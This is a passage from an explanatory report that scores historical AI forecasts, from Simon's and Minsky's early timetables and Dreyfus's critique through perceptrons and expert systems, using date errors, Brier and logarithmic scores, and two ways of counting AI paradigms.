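# How well past AI forecasts did: extending the current method versus predicting a new one

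## Two styles of AI forecast and how to score them

AI forecasting is the practice of stating in advance what computer programs will be able to do, and when. People have done it since the field began in the 1950s, and enough of their predicted dates have passed to check the results. Many forecasts follow one of two styles. In the first, the forecaster plots the best programs' yearly scores on a test and extends the line to find the year it reaches human level. In the second, the forecaster expects the line to flatten because the current method lacks something the test requires, and predicts that reaching human level will take a different method. The two forecasters may name the same year but disagree about which method will produce the ability.

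The disagreement matters to anyone planning for future AI, because they must picture either stronger versions of today's systems or something else. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, drew a similar contrast between extrapolating from current abilities and reasoning from the difficulty of a task. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the better guide for tasks that AI can already do tolerably, but much the worse one for tasks that it cannot do at all. This claim can be tested against the historical record. But Erdil's second method includes estimates that combine the brain's computing power with the growth of hardware, which also extrapolate a trend. The split into two styles is therefore a start, but probably too coarse for scoring.

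### Paradigms, and two ways to count them

A paradigm here means the family of methods from which the AI systems of a period get their abilities, such as hand-written rules or trained neural networks (webs of simple numerical units whose connections a program adjusts using examples). Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made the word famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains his view that a mature science has long "normal" phases, in which researchers share theories, instruments and model solutions and use them to solve puzzles. They ignore or explain away results that don't fit, until these anomalies pile up and a rival set of commitments may take over. Kuhn also held that no rule fixes how much weight an anomaly deserves. Many disagreements between AI forecasters are about how much weight to give a failure. When a program fails at something,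 one camp sees a puzzle that researchers can soon solve with the current method, while the other sees a sign that the method is finished.

Economists have a version of this idea that bears more directly on forecasting. Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, describe a technological paradigm as a body of knowledge with its own ways of solving problems, and a trajectory as the fairly regular progress that comes from developing that paradigm. On their account, this regularity breaks down mainly when the body of knowledge changes. If so, extending a trend in a straight line should forecast progress well within a paradigm but poorly when the paradigm changes. Whether AI progress follows this pattern is an open question, since a score can keep rising while the methods that produce it change.

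The dominant method in AI has changed several times since the Dartmouth summer workshop gave the field its name in 1956. For about three decades, most researchers wrote symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to explicit facts. *Space AI* (2025) gives as examples Logic Theorist, which proved theorems, and MYCIN, a medical program made of if-then rules. From about 1990, statistical machine learning, in which a program fits its parameters to data, increasingly replaced them. In 2012 AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs, began the period of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Until about 2019 the leading systems were supervised networks, which learn from examples labelled with the right answers. Pretrained language models such as GPT-3, which learn from huge amounts of raw text, came next. Reasoning models followed in 2024. These are language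 models trained by reinforcement (training by reward) to work through a problem at length before they answer. The leading systems of late 2026 still build on this combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

A calendar like this can put individual systems in the wrong paradigm. *Space AI* lists the IBM chess computer Deep Blue among the achievements of the machine-learning era, but its strength came mostly from fast search and chess knowledge that people had built in. This report therefore assigns each case a paradigm based on the system's method, regardless of the year.

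The number of AI paradigms depends on how broadly one defines them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a broad count of three: symbolic AI, classical statistical learning and deep learning, with everything since 2012 in the last. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also treats 2012 to 2023 as one period, in which developers trained ever-larger models, but then describes reasoning by reinforcement learning as "an additional paradigm". Erdil divides the period further, with one switch from supervised prediction to generative AI and another when models began to use more computing power on each answer. This fine count separates supervised networks, pretrained language models and reasoning models. The technology doesn't dictate either count. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds no clean boundary even between AI's two main paradigms, which evolved slowly over decades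 and now mix in hybrid systems.

Whether a forecast was right can depend on which count is used. Suppose somebody wrote in 2017 that deep learning would never produce a decent essay but that a new paradigm would. Language models were writing decent essays a few years later. The forecast failed on the broad count, because language models are deep learning, but it arguably succeeded on the fine count, because pretraining on raw text was a new method. The broad count favours people who extrapolate and the fine count favours people who predict replacements, so anyone free to choose the count afterwards can choose the winner. Every case is therefore judged under both counts. If the verdicts agree, the choice of count does not matter for that case.

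### Six kinds of forecast

Extrapolations differ in what the forecaster extends. In a method extrapolation, the forecaster predicts that the current technique will reach a stated ability with further development. In a trend extrapolation, the forecaster projects a measured score, such as a chess rating or a result on a benchmark (a standard test), whatever technique produces it. In a resource extrapolation, the forecaster projects computing power or another input and infers ability from it, which requires an extra assumption about how much of the input the ability needs.

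Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They call trend extrapolation a "non-causal" model because it extends a pattern without explaining what drives it. This makes it hard to criticise, since there is no proposed cause to check. They suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have held.

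Forecasts of a discontinuity also come in three kinds. In a stall forecast, the current method falls short of a stated ability. In a successor forecast, a different method, named or unnamed, supplies that ability. In a jump forecast, the ability arrives much faster than the earlier trend suggests. People often make stall and successor forecasts together, but neither implies the other. A forecaster can expect the current method to stall without expecting another to succeed, or expect a better method to arrive before the current one stalls.

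Armstrong and colleagues give a reason to expect some of these forecasts to be harder than others. They distinguish "grind", which is fairly predictable because hard work and resources can be trusted to reach the goal, from "insight", which is not because somebody must have a new idea. A method or resource extrapolation assumes that grind will be enough. A successor forecast usually assumes that insight is needed, and even a forecaster who is right about that has little to go on when predicting the date. They also caution that basing a forecast on grind doesn't make it more accurate unless there is a good case that grind will be enough.

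Scoring a forecast of a sudden jump in progress requires a unit for the jump's size. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts uses the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. If a score has been rising two points a year and a single new system adds ten, that is a jump of five years. The group's chess example, from 2007, is a jump of a bit over five years. Large jumps are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) lists ten events in the history of technology worth more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 smaller or less robust ones. The unit doesn't work for an ability that had no earlier score, because any rise from zero equals infinitely many years of progress, and AI Impacts sets such cases aside. This is a problem for AI forecasts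 because many of the disputed abilities started at or near zero. A forecast of a jump in one of them can be checked only against some broader measure with a history.

A forecaster can be right on one kind of forecast and wrong on another. In an invented example, the best translation program in 2000 scores 40 out of 100 on an exam where professionals score 85, and the record has been rising three points a year. Ana predicts that programs will reach 85 in 2015 because programmers will keep adding grammar rules. Ben predicts that grammar rules will never get past 60 because languages have too many exceptions, so no program will reach 85 before 2040. Rule-based programs stall at 55 in 2005 because of those exceptions. Programs that learn from translated texts replace them and reach 85 in 2016. Ana's trend extrapolation was almost exact, but her method extrapolation was wrong. Ben's stall forecast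 was right, but his date was off by decades because he didn't allow for a successor to grammar rules.

### Scoring dates and probabilities

The score for a dated forecast is its signed error, the forecast year minus the year the event happened, so a negative score means the forecast was too early. Ana scores −1, and Ben, who gave only a lower limit, scores +24 or more. If the event still has not happened, the error keeps growing, so a forecast of "by 1986" for something not yet done in late 2026 scores −40 or worse. The date of writing also matters, because a five-year error is much more serious on a six-year forecast than on a forty-year one.

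Some forecasts can't be scored until someone extracts a checkable claim from them. Armstrong and colleagues do this even for philosophical arguments. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain self-referring sentence about itself. Armstrong and colleagues extract the weaker claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. Extraction usually weakens this kind of forecast, and scorers may be tempted to do it generously for forecasters they like and harshly for their opponents.

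Where the forecaster gave a probability, two standard scores apply. Write p for the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is (p − y)². The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened; with logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits. Lower is better for both. Say a forecaster gives 20% to a program passing some exam by a certain date, and it passes. The Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the logarithmic score is about 2.3 bits. A rival who said 60% gets 0.16 and 0.7 bits. Anyone who says 50% gets 0.25 and exactly 1 bit whatever happens, which makes a handy mark to beat. (Some works, including Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, sum the Brier score over both possible outcomes, which doubles every value.)

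Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that both scores are "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p has an expected penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of this penalty with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q, so stating a probability above or below q raises the expected penalty.

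Proper scores can still rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose two events both happen, and Cara gave them probabilities of 1% and 95%, while Dan gave each 25%. Cara has the better average Brier score, 0.49 against 0.56, but the worse logarithmic score, 3.4 bits against 2, because it penalizes her heavily for nearly ruling out something that happened. Greenberg points out that the total logarithmic score measures how probable the forecaster made the whole run of outcomes, if the events are independent. That probability is about 1 in 105 for Cara and 1 in 16 for Dan. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who was certain and wrong, which Greenberg considers a defect in a training program because one bad answer outweighs all the others. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

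Most older forecasts say "will" or "never" without giving a probability. Reading "never" as 0% would assign a number the forecaster didn't give, and a logarithmic score would then penalize them infinitely if the event happened. These forecasts are therefore scored by date error or as right or wrong, with no probability score. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) warns that forecasters can get low Brier scores just by choosing easy questions, and corrects for this by comparing people who answered the same question. With only one or two forecasters per historical question, there are too few people to compare, so a Brier score of 0.1 in one case and 0.3 in another doesn't show who forecast better.

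### The reason and the scoring entry

Ana's date was good, but anyone who had trusted her bad explanation would have hired grammarians. The stated reason is therefore marked separately from the error, as right, partly right, wrong, or none given. Each case ends with an entry in the same form, shown here for the invented case.

| Forecast and date | Kind | Outcome | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
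| Ana, 2000: programs score 85 in 2015 | Trend | Reached 85 in 2016 | −1 year | Wrong: learning did it, not rules |
| Ana, 2000: added rules will reach 85 | Method | Rules stuck at 55 | Wrong on both counts | None given |
| Ben, 2000: rules never pass 60 | Stall | Rules stuck at 55 | Right on both counts | Right |
| Ben, 2000: no program scores 85 before 2040 | Stall | Reached 85 in 2016 | +24 years or more | Wrong: left out a successor |

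The two counts agree in this example because the move from rules to learning is a change of paradigm on either one.

### Hindsight bias

Whoever fills in such a table already knows the outcomes, and that knowledge distorts judgement through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it was beforehand. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes experiments from 1975 in which students read a short account of an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some students were not told the outcome, while others were told that one of the four had happened, often falsely. Students who were told nothing put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. A false report of a Gurkha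 victory raised the probability given to that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 comparisons, students rated the reported outcome as more likely than those told nothing did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the outcome did not undo the effect.

The exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. The evidence for the bias goes beyond that one paper, though. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 scholarly papers on it, in fields from medical diagnosis to auditing. They distinguish three forms: misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believing that the event was inevitable, and believing that one could have foreseen it. They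 also report that the better the story, the stronger the bias. The history of AI makes a very good story, with stubborn outsiders and sudden victories, so the risk is high. They find that it helps to consider other causes that could have produced the same outcome.

Forecasts are scored only on what was written at the time, not on the forecaster's later explanations, a rule Armstrong and colleagues also recommend. An interview in which somebody recalls having expected neural networks all along does not count without a dated text, and a later clarification does not make a failed date correct. The outcome may settle whether a stated reason was true, but it cannot show that the forecaster was foolish to believe it. If the original wording allowed two readings, the entry gives the score under each.

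## The founders' timetables and Dreyfus's objections, 1956–1973

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, working on what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The four expected a well-chosen group to make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. They wrote that computers might be too slow and have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the bigger obstacle was that nobody could write programs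 that made full use of the existing machines.

The Dartmouth proposal gave no date for human-level ability, and its phrase "a significant advance" is too loose to score. Armstrong and colleagues think an impartial reader in 1955 would have had good reason to trust the four researchers behind it. Some of them had built computers or programming languages, and all were used to turning hard problems into simple models that worked. Nobody had yet noticed that tasks people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, can be far harder to program than long calculations. A sceptic could still have pointed to the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

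### What the first programs did

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, attacked the field but also recorded its early results. The Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, looked for proofs in formal logic. It could not try every possible sequence of steps, so it used heuristics, rules of thumb for picking promising steps. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Two years later the same team's General Problem Solver compared its current state with the goal, picked out a difference, applied a rule to reduce it, and repeated. It could solve puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. Arthur Samuel's checkers program searched ahead through possible moves, scored the resulting positions and improved with practice. It beat a former Connecticut champion.

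Newell, Shaw and Simon expected this approach to go much further because they thought that people solve problems in the same way. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they sought a theory that would predict how people perform and identify the processes they use. If human thought is a heuristic search through symbols, a new task needs only new heuristics. Newell (1983) similarly described the field's history as a series of tasks that programs did crudely at first and then better. Chess had a special place in this plan. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, quotes a history according to which the early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human intellect.

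### The timetables

On 14 November 1957 Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were now machines that could think, learn and create. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the talk as joint work. It contained four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.
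- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of programs, or of statements about programs.

Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's reasoning. He admitted that successful heuristic programs were still very few, but thought that they and the speed of research justified the dates. He was extrapolating from the existing method, as he, Newell and Shaw did in 1958 when they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence".

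By November 1967 no computer was chess champion (one first beat the champion in 1997), none had found an important theorem, and most psychologists were not writing their theories as programs. The music forecast is harder to judge because Simon didn't say which critics would count. A "competent judge" had already told him that music composed by a computer at the University of Illinois was aesthetically interesting, so a generous scorer could call this forecast nearly met on the day he made it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech at the time.

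Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people can keep jobs that machines can also do. The passage qualifies Simon's forecast about the labour market more than his forecast about machines, so the technical claim still counts as a miss.

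Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, was vaguer. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 30 years, his deadline was 1997. Computers that year could not hold a conversation or reliably name the objects in a photograph.

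Muehlhauser lists several forecasts by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted an "explosive development in science", led by machines that design better machines, for 1978. By 1970 his date for an "ultraintelligent machine", one far beyond the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, was about 1994, give or take ten years. The targets differ a little, but his date moved 16 years later in the eight years between 1962 and 1970. In 1965 he also called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" before the end of the century. Because he gave a probability above 50% to something that did not happen, his Brier score for that forecast is worse than 0.25, the score for a 50% forecast.

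Good thought the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, "totally unable to play draughts". He expected a machine baby to cost many times more than that, and a machine Newton only slightly more than the baby. He was predicting a new method rather than extrapolating from game-playing programs, and he placed the difficulty in abilities that Newell and Simon had left for later.

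People often attribute a still bolder forecast to Minsky. In *Life* magazine in 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who worked on the Stanford robot it described, said many of its direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the machine could explore the moon for months by itself when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky recalled having agreed at the time with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing it is from 1981. No known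 text by Minsky contains the three-to-eight-year forecast, so it gets no score.

The only survey from the period, from 1972, gives some idea of how typical these men were. Michie published it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that (the figures add to 101 because of rounding). AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* cautions that little is known about the method, including whether Michie ran the poll himself. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that there seem to have been only five answer options, so somebody who thought 35 years might have ticked 50.

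Nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected to wait longer than Simon or Minsky had suggested. They answered five years after Simon's deadline, so the survey can't show what the field believed in 1960. The great majority of early papers contain no dates, so most researchers may have had doubts all along and seen no reason to publish them.

### Dreyfus's argument

Brey (2001) recounts that RAND hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus through his brother, who worked there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's research.

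Dreyfus began his report by noting that researchers in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had all succeeded early on easy cases, promised more, and then slowed down. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960 and had not improved since. Herbert Gelernter had written in 1960 that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, and they had not. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and one of its pioneers now called the outlook for high-quality translation "grim". Dreyfus asked whether progress was merely getting harder or whether the researchers were like a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon.

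Dreyfus based his argument on how people avoid the difficulties that stopped the programs. A chess player considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move, yet notices at once that a rook is undefended. On Dreyfus's account, the player first "zeroes in" on part of the board, guided by cues at the edge of awareness, and only then starts "counting out" moves one by one, while programs could only count out. He argued that people also see what is essential in a problem. When Newell, Shaw and Simon added planning to their problem solver, they sorted its twelve rules of logic into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran, so the programmers had supplied the insight.

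Dreyfus argued that understanding language requires a tolerance for ambiguity. He borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a disillusioned translation researcher. In a story about a child who has lost his toy box, we read, "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" means a playpen because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. A program would need that knowledge and countless other facts, and a way to find the relevant ones without searching through them all. Dreyfus thought that recognising a face or a painter's style required all of these abilities, and he noted that members of a category may not share any feature that a programmer could list.

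Dreyfus then turned to the assumption behind the optimism, that thinking consists of discrete steps like those of a program. When people's reports of their own reasoning didn't match the program's steps, Newell and Simon suggested that the missing steps might be unconscious. Dreyfus objected that this assumed the theory in order to defend it. He also considered a better argument for AI, that the brain is a physical system and so a digital computer could in principle simulate it. He accepted the principle but thought it useless in practice, because nobody knew the equations describing the brain and solving them would take far too long.

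Dreyfus's conclusion went beyond the programs of 1965. He divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought programs would do well at rote association and simple formal problems, but make only limited progress on complex formal ones such as chess. For everyday activities with no fixed rules, such as translating or recognising varied patterns, his table listed "None" under suitable programs. He wrote in one place that the boundary "may be near" and in another that it "is near". He thought researchers should build tools for people and computers to use together, and in the long run look to "non-digital automata".

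### Where Dreyfus was right and wrong

Armstrong and colleagues find Dreyfus's report remarkably prescient for the work of an outsider, and right for the right reasons about ambiguity, context and unconscious recognition. The history supports this judgment, since symbolic programs stalled on ordinary language and object recognition, and the systems that eventually did well at both learned from examples. Dreyfus had written that a computer could understand natural language only if its programmers got it to learn about the world.

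Dreyfus also read the evidence on heuristics well. The logician Hao Wang had written a program without heuristics that proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's theorems in under five minutes, and Dreyfus observed that such programs had done at least as well as heuristic ones wherever anyone had compared them. Yet this did not make him optimistic about chess, where fast search on a digital computer later succeeded.

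Dreyfus was wrong about the boundary and about the need for non-digital machines. By 2014, Armstrong and colleagues could list digital computers that beat everyone at chess, translated most passages understandably and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which is full of wordplay. Dreyfus had dismissed simulation because he considered only a physically exact copy of the brain, but artificial neural networks turned out not to need that much detail. They run on ordinary digital hardware and pick up cues that nobody could write down as rules.

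Muehlhauser offers a more charitable reading. He argues that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the symbolic techniques of the time, and on that reading the boundary was real. This fits parts of the report but not the summary, in which Dreyfus wrote that further progress on the hard areas must await "computers of an entirely different sort".

### The perceptron

The rival method was already on the Dartmouth agenda under the heading "Neuron Nets", and Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described two schools, one that used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, and another that used statistics and took learning.

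The best-known product of the learning school was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and "fires" if the sum is above a threshold. After a wrong answer, it adjusts the weights slightly to bring the sum closer to giving the right answer. If some set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, this procedure will find such a set.

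Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that for some simple tasks no such weights exist. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The unit must fire for either input alone, so a > t and b > t, and therefore a + b > 2t. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative, and 2t is at least t. So a + b > t, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1. Their main theorems concerned larger perceptrons that add up the outputs of many small detectors, each covering a few points of an image. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of dark points is odd only if at least one detector covers the whole image. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that cover more and more points, without limit, as the image gets bigger.

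The proofs are correct, but they apply only to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. An extra layer solves the two-input problem. One unit fires if either input is on, another fires if both are on, and the output fires when only the "either" unit does. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers could do more, but their intuitive judgement was that the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and they invited others to confirm or reject it. They were predicting that the method would stall, and many readers treated this prediction as part of the proof. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing.

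The book was probably not the only cause. Researchers also had no widely known way to train the middle layers, and their networks were small. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth proposers, had pointed out in 1963 that simulated networks had a few thousand neurons at best. In the 1980s backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust the weights in every layer, made many-layered networks practical for small tasks. By 2019, fifty years after the book, such networks were the leading method for recognising images and translating text.

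### Could a careful reader in 1965 have known?

Armstrong and colleagues think readers had good reasons to reject Dreyfus. He had no background in computing, he contradicted the experts dogmatically, and philosophy had contributed little to AI outside logic. The experts were not impressed either, and Papert drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he treats Dreyfus's report as a revival of an "old game of generating curious arguments".

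Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to them, but would probably have sided with the doubters after more than 40 hours, especially if he had read Dreyfus. He admits he can't know how the report would read to someone ignorant of the next fifty years. He is right to worry about this, because hindsight can distort such judgements.

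Still, a reader could have doubted the timetables without relying on Dreyfus's philosophical argument about the fringes of consciousness. Gelernter's deadline had passed, and Simon's chess deadline was two years away while the best programs still played badly. The case for a permanent stall was weaker, because Samuel's checkers program had kept improving and Wang's prover had gone far beyond the Logic Theorist within a few years.

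Researchers with better credentials also had doubts. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait. Shannon said at the same panel that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. This description fits neural networks fairly well, although today's networks get this property from software. But in 1963 Shannon expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, and nothing spectacular from simulated neurons in that time unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

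A careful reader could have known to distrust the dates, and could reasonably have guessed that heuristics alone would not produce good translation. Predicting which method would replace heuristics was much harder. The perceptron was already known, but it had achieved little, and even Shannon, who described its key property, expected no quick results from it.

### Scores

Errors for events that have not happened run to late 2026. The broad and fine counts agree throughout.

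| Forecast and date | Kind | Outcome | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is chess champion by 1967 | Method | Computer beat the champion in 1997 | −30 years | Partly right: search worked, but mainly through speed |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem by 1967 | Method | Missed | Decades too early; exact date depends on "important" | Wrong |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music of aesthetic value by 1967 | Method | No agreed test | Not scored | Not scored |
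| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs by 1967 | Method | Has not happened | −59 years or worse | Wrong |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work by 1980 | Method | Has not happened | −46 years or worse | Wrong |
| Good, 1962: machine-led explosion in science in 1978 | Jump | Has not happened | −48 years or worse | None given for the date |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | Jump | Did not happen | Brier score above 0.25 | None given for the date |
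| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine in 1994, ±10 years | Jump | Has not happened | −32 years or worse; −22 from the latest date | None given for the date |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved within a generation (1997) | Method | Missed | About −29 years or worse | Wrong |
| *Life*, 1970: average human intelligence in 3 to 8 years | Disputed | Did not happen | Not scored: Minsky denied it | Not scored |
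| 1972 survey, 27%: adult human level by 1992 | Not stated | Has not happened | −34 years or worse | None given |
| 1972 survey, 32%: between 1992 and 2022 | Not stated | Has not happened | −4 years or worse | None given |
| 1972 survey, 42%: after 2022 | Not stated | Consistent so far | Right so far | None given |
| Dreyfus, 1965: symbolic programs stall on language and recognition | Stall | They stalled | Right on both counts | Right |
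| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers are near their limit | Stall | They went far past it | Wrong on both counts; right if "digital" means symbolic | Wrong: left out learning networks |
| Dreyfus, 1965: the hard areas need non-digital machines | Successor | Digital machines did it | Wrong on both counts | Wrong |
| Shannon, 1961: recognition and translation may need computers with diffuse functions | Successor | Neural networks, run on digital computers | Partly right on both counts | Partly right |
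| Minsky and Papert, 1969: many-layered networks are sterile | Stall | They became the leading method | Wrong on both counts | Wrong: the proofs covered one layer |

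## Expert systems, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc

Dreyfus had objected that Newell, Shaw and Simon supplied the insight themselves when they told their program which rules of logic were essential. In the 1970s many AI researchers began to supply human insight deliberately. They turned from general problem solvers to expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. By the mid-1980s companies were paying for these systems, and some forecasters expected the method to achieve much more.

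### How an expert system works

R1, a program at the computer maker Digital Equipment, helped staff turn customers' orders into complete, working machines. A toy version might have three rules:

- If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
- If the order has more circuit boards than the cabinet has slots, add a second cabinet.
- If the order has a second cabinet, add a second power supply.

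Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and enough boards to fill the cabinet. R1 adds the missing controller. That makes one board too many, so it adds a second cabinet, and then a power supply to run it. No single rule connects disk drives with power supplies, so R1 gets from one to the other by applying several rules in turn. R1 worked forward like this, from the facts to their consequences, while Mycin, a medical program, worked backward from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it.

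In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) called both reasoning methods simple and argued that such programs got their power from specific knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum had helped build Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut these to about 14.7 million, further chemical knowledge cut them to about 1.07 million, and rules for reading one more type of measurement left a single candidate. A computer would have had to run about 43 million times faster to match that by blind search.

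Expert systems needed a new set of rules for each field, because rules about disk drives are useless for diagnosing infections. Specialists could rarely list their own rules, so engineers built a rough program, let the specialists correct its mistakes, and added rules until it was good enough. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 50 to 1,000 rules would make a program competent at many useful narrow tasks.

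Outside its field, an expert system had no general knowledge to use. One example is a skin-disease program that might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. Connecting many expert systems didn't solve this, because each one simplified the world differently. If somebody drills a hole through the base of a milling machine, a factory worker sees that the machine can still hold large parts but that small ones may fall through. A typical scheduling program couldn't work that out, because its description of the machine wasn't detailed enough.

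### What companies bought

Expert systems did well commercially. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, R1 was saving Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and two years later the company had 40 expert systems in use. DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and saved an estimated $10 million a year. Returns therefore varied widely, with R1 alone saving four times as much as DuPont's 100 systems together. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1985, it was sensible to extrapolate that firms would build many more of these programs.

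Most of the optimism seems to have been about products like these. Muehlhauser cites a collection of published forecasts that contains only three predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all based on computing power rather than expert systems. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but was mostly about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. In it, Patrick Winston, a leading researcher at MIT, worried that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and then disappointment, as had happened before.

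Scoring the whole boom as a failed forecast of human-level AI would therefore be unfair. Companies got useful narrow programs, and rule-based software is still common in business. But the collection seems to have missed a 1987 forecast by Lenat and Feigenbaum, who gave a rough date for a system with human-level knowledge. The decade's two big projects also aimed well beyond configuring computers, and their goals can be scored separately.

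### The Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, which it called the fifth generation. Work began in 1982. The planners wanted machines with many processors that would draw logical inferences in parallel from large stores of knowledge. People would talk or write to these machines in ordinary language, and the machines would translate between languages. The plan extended the current method, since it assumed that the kind of reasoning used in expert systems would reach these abilities with faster hardware and more knowledge.

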